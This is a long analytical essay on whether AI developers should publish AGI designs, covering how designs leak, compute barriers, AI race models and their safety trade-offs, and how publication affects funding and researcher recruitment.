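Secrets leave a company most easily through its employees. They can't forget what they learned, and knowing which experiments failed may help a new employer as much as any document. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), the podcaster Raj Shamani asked Sam Altman why Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all left OpenAI and started rival projects. Altman answered, without naming any of them, that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake. If he is right, the fear that a design could reach the wrong people also encourages those who know it to leave.

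The law offers limited protection. Noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival, are mostly void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Experts interviewed in *New Tech, Diluted Noncompetes Drive Up Trade Secret Cases* (Weld, 2026) said such agreements were becoming harder to enforce more generally, while AI tools made it easier for departing staff to take secrets. They linked both trends to a rise in trade-secret cases. Lawsuit counts don't include engineers who take only what they remember, so nobody knows how much of the followers' progress came this way.

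Staff can also talk to outsiders without leaving. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 because it suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The three dispute its account and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. When Anthropic gave staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's, it excluded model architectures because they had a high risk of leaking.

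Leaks to the press usually contain less than a rival would need. Olson recounts in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that the public heard about Astra's recurrent depth two days before OpenAI launched the model. The reports named the technique but did not explain how OpenAI had made it work in a leading model. A rival could still use them to choose which experiments to run.

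A thief can take the details as well. In the best-documented case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so he took the means of training large models more than the design of any particular model. The convictions did not depend on anyone having built a system from the files, and the case is poor evidence of how much such a theft helps a developer catch up. It does show that one employee could copy secrets for months at a wealthy company with a large security staff.

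OpenAI may have been an easier target. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the company's practices who said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The newspaper reports that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. The charge is not a conviction, and the newspaper does not report that a design reached anyone. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

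Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while AI systems are rapidly improving one another (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His proposal implies that developers can't yet keep secrets from a determined state.

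Secrecy can limit who gets a design even when security is weak, so weak security alone is not a reason to publish. A spy delivers the design to one government or company, and the thief has a reason to keep it from others, whereas publication delivers it to every careless developer with enough computing power. Poor security weakens the case for secrecy most if the designer's main worry is a hostile state, and much less if it is many careless companies.

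A follower can also learn from a rival's product without seeing its design. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek trained smaller models this way on answers from its R1 model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Chinese company MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. These figures come from an interested party, and they measure the scale of the alleged distillation, not how much it improved the companies' models.

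DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its data included text written by OpenAI's models. Even successful distillation copies a model's abilities but doesn't reveal how its developer built it. A developer that relies on distillation can catch up with a rival's present system but may have trouble building the next one. Catching up may be enough for a careless developer that only wants a capable system to sell.

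There is direct evidence that all these routes exist, but very little about their relative importance. Distillation is probably the easiest to use at scale because it needs only access to a product. Employees are the most likely source of a design's tacit details, since they can answer questions about what went wrong. Theft could be more valuable than either, but it is hard to assess because successful thieves keep it secret.

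### A design without computing power

Computing power is still a large obstacle for anyone who has a design and nothing else. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 an hour this comes to about $5.6 million, without salaries or earlier experiments. A group with eight of these chips would need about 40 years:

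$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}}{8\ \text{chips}}\approx 348{,}500\ \text{hours}\approx 40\ \text{years}$$

A small group could rent more chips, but it would need millions of dollars and a cloud company that did not look closely at its customers. V3 was also cheap for its time. Gleave spoke of training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If AGI requires that much, Hibbard was right that computing costs would at first keep small hostile groups from using a published design, though those costs would not stop careless companies or hostile governments.

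This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a system that takes 40 years to train on eight chips today would take about 18 months on the same chips in three years. The group would need the later improvements as well as the original design, but published improvements are available to everyone and some unpublished ones would leak. Nobody can take back a published design, so anyone deciding whether to publish one has to consider who will be able to train the system several years later.

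Open weights remove much of the obstacle sooner. The additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost DeepSeek about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost of V3. DeepSeek had released V3's weights, so another group could start from them without paying to train V3 itself. Publishing a design is therefore more dangerous if it improves a model that people can already download than if it requires training a new one from scratch. A hostile group with capable engineers and a few hundred thousand dollars could use the first kind.

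### Four months behind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models took about four months to match the abilities of the best models of any kind. This lag does not by itself show that secrecy would keep a developer ahead for only four months.

The measured lag reflects much more than disclosure. Open-weight developers do their own research, buy chips, hire people from rivals and learn from other models' outputs. They can also read each other's papers. A company that made a discovery privately and then released the weights of a model built with it would shorten the lag without disclosing a method or learning one from the leaders. If the United States let Chinese companies buy more chips, the lag might shrink even if nobody published anything new.

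Comparing models by release date may also understate how far outsiders are behind the frontier, because Kokotajlo guesses that companies use their best models internally for three to nine months before announcing them. Test scores may make followers look closer than they are, since developers can train models to do well on familiar kinds of test. Most of the models compared also use broadly similar methods, so a follower that can match an improved version of a familiar design in four months may still take years to find an unfamiliar one.

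The lag is more useful as a measure of how long a hostile group must wait to download a model with a given level of ability. If someone releases open weights for an AGI four months after the first company builds one, hostile groups will no longer need the design. Keeping the design secret would then have delayed groups that can afford to run the model by at most four months, however long the method stayed hidden.

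### When AI can rediscover the method

AI itself could make secrets shorter-lived. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* reports that Joshua Achiam, in a talk published on 13 November 2026, argued that confidentiality will be a less effective defence than it has been. Achiam joined OpenAI as a research scientist in 2017 and was its Chief Futurist in early 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but has since left that post. The Japanese columnist who reported his talk reasons that once AI automates scientific research, a rival can use it to arrive at the same technology without stealing anything, and says AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings on its own.

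This is more convincing for a theorem than for a training method. An AI system can check a proof with little computing power, but finding out whether a new architecture works at scale usually requires training a large model. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so an AI that could run only small experiments might have proposed it and then rejected it. For now, automated rediscovery probably helps companies that have both strong AI systems and many chips, and these companies were already the most likely to find the design themselves.

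In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, better AI increases $d$ for strong followers, who become more likely to find an unpublished design in time, so publishing it makes less difference to them. But AI assistants can also read a paper, write the missing code and diagnose failed training runs, which increases $a$ for weaker groups. These groups could do more with a published design than they can today, even if they still couldn't discover it themselves. The Goldilocks zone would move towards less capable developers, who are far more numerous.

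## What does disclosure do to competition between developers?

Publishing a design also changes how developers treat one another, including those that would have found it themselves. Bostrom thought this effect mattered more than any change in the speed of progress, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data. More groups can then build systems nearly as good as the best.

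A developer whose lead has been shortened by publication may be unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still finish three months ahead. If publication has cut the lead to three months, a rival catches up when the safety work is half done, and the developer has to skip the rest or let the rival go first.

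A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce a system's performance. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept the slow version for a while and use the time to find a better method of control, or to negotiate an agreement that stops others from launching the fast version. A developer with a rival just behind would lose its lead if it used the slow version.

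Both problems get worse as the number of competitors grows, because one careless group is enough for development to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each group near the front has a 10% chance of being careless, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is careless is then 27% with three groups and 65% with ten. Agreeing to slow down would also be harder with more groups.

This argument applies most strongly to a design that is nearly ready to use. Bostrom accepted that if advanced AI is far off, ideas published today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. The argument is weaker if the lead comes mostly from chips, because a rival that reads the design still lacks the chips. A developer could publish early and stop later, as Sutskever wanted OpenAI to do. But if it can stop whenever it likes, publishing early does not credibly commit it to sharing AGI.

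### Who gains from a closer race

Closer competition makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of AGI, which was one of the OpenAI founders' reasons for openness. Bostrom was less sure which kind of group would gain. If computing power decides who builds AGI first, influence over the future will roughly follow existing wealth and political power, because rich companies can buy chips and governments can control them. If chips are plentiful and only one more idea is needed, openness helps small groups.

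He illustrated the second possibility with a deliberately simple model. AGI needs $k$ key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of $r$ per year. If $n$ researchers work in complete secrecy for $y$ years, their chance of finding all the ideas is

$$\left(1-\exp(-rny)\right)^k$$

Let $r$ be 0.01 and give each group five years. A group of 10 researchers has a 39% chance of finding any one idea, and a group of 100 has a 99% chance. If AGI needs five ideas, the large group is about 100 times as likely to find them all. If everybody shares their ideas and only the last one is missing, a group's chance of finding it first is roughly proportional to its size, so the large group is only about ten times as likely to win.

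Bostrom did not know whether ideas or computing power would be the bottleneck. The spread of GPT-3's methods suggests that it is computing power, so publishing a design today would probably strengthen large companies and governments more than small groups.

He also doubted that several competing AIs would keep each other under control. Developers who copy the same published design may also copy its faults, so their systems could all fail in the same way. He judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative on balance for someone trying to minimise the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, although he called all his conclusions tentative.

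### A model of the race

Bostrom's argument leaves open how much safety a developer would give up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models that choice.

In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

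A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. They did this for three states of knowledge. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

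$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\mu}{en}\right)$$

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses

$$s(x)=\min\left(1,\frac{x}{en-e+1}\right)$$

If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its capability lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up:

$$s_{\text{top}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice. To overtake, it has to set its safety level below the leader's by $\Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of $s_{\text{top}}-\Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s_{\text{top}}$. Overtaking is not worth it as long as $s_{\text{top}}$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

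Take two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu=2$. If they know nothing, each chooses $s=2/2=1$, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows its own capability, it chooses $s=x/2$. The stronger team wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives a risk of

$$\int_0^2\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)\frac{x}{2}\,dx=\frac{1}{3}\approx 33\%$$

If both know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Averaging over the possible gaps gives

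$$\int_0^1(1-\Delta)\,\frac{2-\Delta}{2}\,d\Delta=\frac{5}{12}\approx 42\%$$

So each extra piece of knowledge makes the race more dangerous overall. Suppose the stronger team's capability is 1.5. If it knows only that, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25% whatever the rival's capability. If it learns that the rival is at 1.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns that the rival is at 0.3, it chooses complete safety and the risk disappears. Knowing the rival's capability therefore lowers the risk in a one-sided race but raises it in a close one, and with these numbers the increase outweighs the decrease.

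Armstrong and colleagues found an exception: public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot. For two teams with $e$ and $\mu$ both at 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both capabilities. With private knowledge, weak teams take large risks, and one of them often wins.

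### Sharing a design and revealing a capability

Publishing a design changes what rivals can build, but publishing test results alone can also affect competition by changing what rivals believe about the developer's capabilities. Bostrom cited the model as a reason to worry even about publishing test results, because in the model knowledge of capabilities raised the risk without helping anyone build anything.

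The same formulas can be used to roughly estimate the effect of publishing a design. If the design lifts weaker teams towards the leader, capabilities become less spread out, which amounts to a smaller $\mu$. If it lets new teams compete, $n$ goes up. The table shows the effect of one change at a time, starting from the two-team example.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
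|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu=2$, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Spread of capabilities halved ($\mu=1$) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved ($e=0.5$) | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Revealing the capabilities adds about 8 percentage points to the risk. Halving the spread adds at least 25, as does adding three teams. These figures are only as reliable as the model, and nobody knows how far a real design would narrow the spread. But they suggest that worries about publishing a design should apply less strongly to publishing test scores.

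The last row shows one way openness might help. Bostrom thought developers would have less reason to put speed ahead of safety if they expected to share in the benefits of AI even if they lost the race. However, a developer can reduce enmity without publishing a design, by sharing profits, exchanging shares with its rivals or joining them in a project.

In practice the two kinds of disclosure overlap. OpenAI's graphs of o1's performance, for example, probably narrowed the gap as well as revealing it.

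### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but let the weaker side win sometimes. They wrote about two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

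$$\Pr(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. At $m=0$, each state is equally likely to win. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62% of the time if $m=1$ and about 95% if $m=6$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the state with the highest score always wins.

This change can reverse the result about information. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when $m$ was above 6 and safer when it was below. As luck becomes more important, a state gains less by cutting corners, so two rivals who know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble, and these states change their behaviour much less.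 The race was still safest when states did not know even their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expected races to be less decisive early on, or in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. On their account, openness about capabilities helps at that stage but does harm near the end, when everyone knows what to build. Publishing a working AGI design could move a race from the early stage to the late one. It would remove much of the doubt about which approach works while bringing rivals closer together, and their model gives the highest risk when those two conditions combine.

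They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Publishing a design is closer to this case, since several groups might build the system whether or not they come first. The risk rises the more safety depends on the loser's precautions, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the loser is usually the weaker side, which has taken less care.

All of these models give the winner a large reward. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies that reward, from no advantage for the first country to build superintelligence to winner-takes-all. Governments choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If being first is worth little enough, even a selfish government may prefer a moratorium. Publication could reduce the advantage, because a developer that expects rivals to have the same system within weeks gains little by being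 first. In a hard takeoff, though, a lead of a few weeks could be enough to win everything.

### When a smaller gap is safer

Bostrom assumed that a leader with a long lead would use some of it for safety. But a long lead also leaves a rival far behind, who may take desperate risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds to the danger. But between bitter rivals, the shared risk falls if a capable laggard catches up.

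*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also identifies falling behind as a source of danger, though an idealised experiment is weak evidence about companies with boards, investors and safety teams. If these findings apply to AGI, a leader facing one bitter and capable rival might reduce the risk by helping that rival. This is a poor reason to publish, because publication would also help every group that would otherwise stay out of the race.

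### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead share what it knows with a particular rival and ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, two states build up knowledge over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, one state's next discovery will be a breakthrough that wins the race.

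Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

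Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the laggard is only one discovery behind, it thinks it can win and prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, it is too weak for the leader to bother to offer it a deal. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared the race enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, whereas higher enmity makes it harder in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

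The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out, but in some cases this fails where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has to keep its word. For some parameter values in the model, this bargain holds even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing research in secret.

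Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up pursuing weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the bargain. Some countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek a bomb.

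The bargain does not support publishing a design. The leader shares older discoveries one at a time with a rival that has accepted limits, and keeps the last one for itself. If it published everything at once, it would have nothing left to withhold from a rival that broke its promise, and it would also have given its discoveries to others who had accepted no limits.

### Is a secret race calmer?

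In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the safest condition is the one in which developers do not know even their own capability. Secrecy cannot produce that condition, because a developer with a working design has a fairly good idea of its own capability. At most, secrecy can produce the middle case, in which each developer knows its own capability and guesses at the others'.

In the models, everyone knows the true range of capabilities that rivals might have, but real developers can be badly wrong about it. If they mistakenly think a rival is ahead, they may cut corners to catch up. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project in the Second World War. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

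Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge:

- **Large gap, private knowledge.** In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.
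- **Small gap, public knowledge.** The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 for everyone to see. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but now gave it priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later.
- **Small gap, private knowledge.** South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival started a programme in response.
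- **Large gap, public knowledge.** Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race fits less well than it first appears. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Khrushchev also made a boast that nobody could check, instead of just keeping quiet, and the boast frightened his rival without showing how weak he was. An AI company that hints at a secret breakthrough to impress investors could have the same effect.

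Companies also choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have given for announcing progress in a patent race, such as showing strength and commitment or persuading cautious competitors to quit. Rivals who know this will discount good news from a competitor. They may also read silence as a sign of failure, or suspect that the competitor is hiding something important.

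Secrecy can also keep firms racing when they would all like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that jointly advance a technology, with each advance raising the chance of a disaster that hits them all. If the risk is high enough relative to the profits, each firm would prefer to stop provided its rivals stop too. But when firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

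Those firms need to know whether their rivals are still pushing ahead, but not how the rivals' systems work. Reliable evidence that a developer has paused could therefore calm a race without narrowing the gap between developers, whereas a published design would help rivals catch up and wouldn't show who had paused. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, such evidence would achieve little, but keeping capabilities secret wouldn't calm them either.

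## How does disclosure affect funding and the recruitment of researchers?

A developer in a close race can usually hire researchers more easily if it publishes its methods, because many researchers want other people to see their work. But publishing can make it harder to raise money, because investors don't want to pay for discoveries that competitors then use for free.

### Why a company might give an idea away

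Ideas cost much more to find than to copy. Bostrom's survey of the economics of open research starts from the argument that a company needs some kind of monopoly to profit from its discoveries. If it keeps a method secret, it can charge high prices until somebody matches it, and the prospect of that profit encourages it to invest in research. In the meantime, fewer people can use the idea. Joseph Schumpeter and later economists described this trade-off between making full use of existing ideas and paying for new ones.

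Companies also have reasons to do research they plan to publish. Doing research makes them better at understanding other people's. Copying a published idea takes time and effort, so its inventor still has a head start. The inventor can also make money from knowing first that something has become possible. For example, a group with a working AGI design could buy shares in chip makers before publishing it.

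An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that works out how to reach some of its inaccessible ore and profits from it even if every other mining company copies the technique. In AI, the equivalent of the ore is computing power, data and customers. A company with large data centres can publish a training method and still earn money by using it on a larger scale than its rivals. A small group whose only asset is the design would give that asset away by publishing. The big companies whose power Goertzel hoped openness would limit may therefore lose the least from it.

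A developer could also patent a method before describing it in a paper. Its researchers would get the credit, and the company could charge others for using the method. But a patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what rivals do inside their data centres.

The effect on investment depends on whether everyone has to publish. A rule that pushed all developers towards openness could reduce investment, but it would also save them money on patent disputes, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He was more confident that one developer's decision to publish would speed up progress, but he assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the profit it gave up on things unrelated to technology. AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips and salaries, so losing revenue by publishing could slow a developer's own research while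 helping everyone else's.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

One reason researchers want to publish is to show colleagues and future employers what they can do. Bostrom expected this motive to be strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from building a reputation. An employer that lets them publish might therefore be able to pay them less.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999; final version 2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much less pay scientists accept when a company lets them publish. Comparing salaries across companies is misleading because companies that allow publication may hire better scientists, who can ask for more money anywhere. Stern therefore compared different job offers to the same person.

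He surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs in 1998 and 1999. Sixty-six of them had more than one research offer, and 123 of their offers came with enough detail for the salary analysis. In simplified form, his model was

$$\ln(w_{ij})=a_i+bP_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the salary in offer $j$ to person $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. The term $a_i$ captures whatever makes a person valuable to every employer, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. When Stern left out $a_i$, permission to publish seemed to make no difference to pay ($b=0.03$). When he included it, $b$ was −0.27, which means that the offers allowing publication paid about 24% less. Stern summarised the discount as 25%. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so these scientists were giving up roughly $15,000 a year.

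The estimate is less solid than it sounds. More than 90% of the 123 offers allowed publication, so probably only about a dozen did not. When Stern excluded academic jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant.

Later surveys suggest that individuals differ widely from the average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much pay they would require from a company that allowed publication and from one that didn't. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden. The more able scientists tended to want more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering and found some who were unwilling to stop publishing. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a secretive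 company can hire cheaply if it doesn't need the best scientists.

A scientist's reason for wanting to publish also matters to the employer. Sauermann and Roach pointed out that a scientist who accepts lower pay to build a reputation may use that reputation to demand a raise or leave. The employer's savings could then be temporary. A scientist who simply believes in sharing knowledge is more likely to keep accepting lower pay.

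Even a permanent wage discount may be too small to keep an AI company publishing its research. Suppose a company pays 200 researchers $1 million a year each. If Stern's 25% discount applied to them, letting them publish would save $50 million a year. A training method that kept the company ahead of its rivals for a few months could easily be worth more. This would explain why companies that once competed for researchers by letting them publish became less willing to do so as AI became more profitable.

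### From open laboratories to embargoes

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Machine-learning researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) understood that companies allowed papers partly to attract other researchers and look advanced. One industry researcher said their company paid staff extra for publishing. Researchers criticised Apple for not publishing, which many took as a sign that its machine-learning research had not got far. In December 2016, Apple announced that its researchers would start to publish. Sutskever told Musk in private that OpenAI's early openness also helped it recruit.

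ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI companies less willing to publish. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that top AI companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic, by contrast, said it would still publish all its safety research but held back capability findings for competitive reasons.

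In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

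A six-month delay in publishing can deprive a scientist of most of the credit for a discovery, which goes to whoever publishes first. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar ways to train reasoning models in the same week of January 2025. If either company had been under an embargo like DeepMind's, it would have published second.

DeepMind reportedly withheld findings as well as methods. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic account of the same revelations, describes a blocked paper that found Google's Gemini less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind also stopped a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT, apparently because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company said DeepMind doesn't block security research but gives other companies time to fix their flaws before publishing.

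Some researchers left DeepMind. One said that being unable to publish ended a research career. Another complained that the company now cared more about products than about sharing results for the public good, and that staff had not signed up for this. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

### Did secrecy drive researchers away?

Data from 2026 show that DeepMind has become much less dominant in hiring. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about 12 people for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

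Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Current and former staff told Nolan about other causes, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Another Fortune report (2026) describes delayed models and a dispute with staff over defence contracts. Some people also disliked the shift from open-ended science to building products, which would have bothered them even if they could still publish.

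The best evidence that secrecy alone doesn't explain the departures is where people went. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes much about how it builds its best models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was one of those who chose Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had already moved him to a team working to improve its coding models. A researcher in his position may care more about what he works on than about whether he can publish it.

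Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Fast growth raises this ratio. If a company grows by a fraction $g$ in a year and hires $r$ people for each departure, its departures are $g/(r-1)$ of the staff it had at the start. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, which gives departure rates of roughly 7% and 21%. These rates are approximate because the growth figures are averages since 2022 and the hiring ratios are for 2025. Still, secrecy about capability research hasn't stopped Anthropic from keeping its staff.

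Even one person's reasons for leaving are often hard to establish. KultureGeek's *OpenAI accusé d'autocensure* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham quit OpenAI in September 2025 because he thought his team had become a propaganda tool, amid claims that the company was holding back studies of AI's harm to jobs. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) lists him among several people who left because the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research, which he said still received most of its computing power and investment. If the first account is right, OpenAI lost a researcher over results that would not have helped anyone build a model.

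Enforcing secrecy can also damage trust among the people who stay. After OpenAI fired the three safety researchers it suspected of leaking, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak has an interest in the dispute, and his claim doesn't show how many people feel this way.

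In late 2026, British staff at DeepMind protested against a contract clause that banned them for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that Google then removed the lifelong part of the ban from new hires' contracts but not from existing ones, although an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who left. The clause covered criticism, not research papers, but such a clause gives people who might one day want to warn the public about a dangerous system a good reason to avoid the employer.

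### Raising money with and without publishing

Investors can't judge a secret design without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information. The problem is especially serious for an unknown group that can't afford to build its system and so has no working model to show instead.

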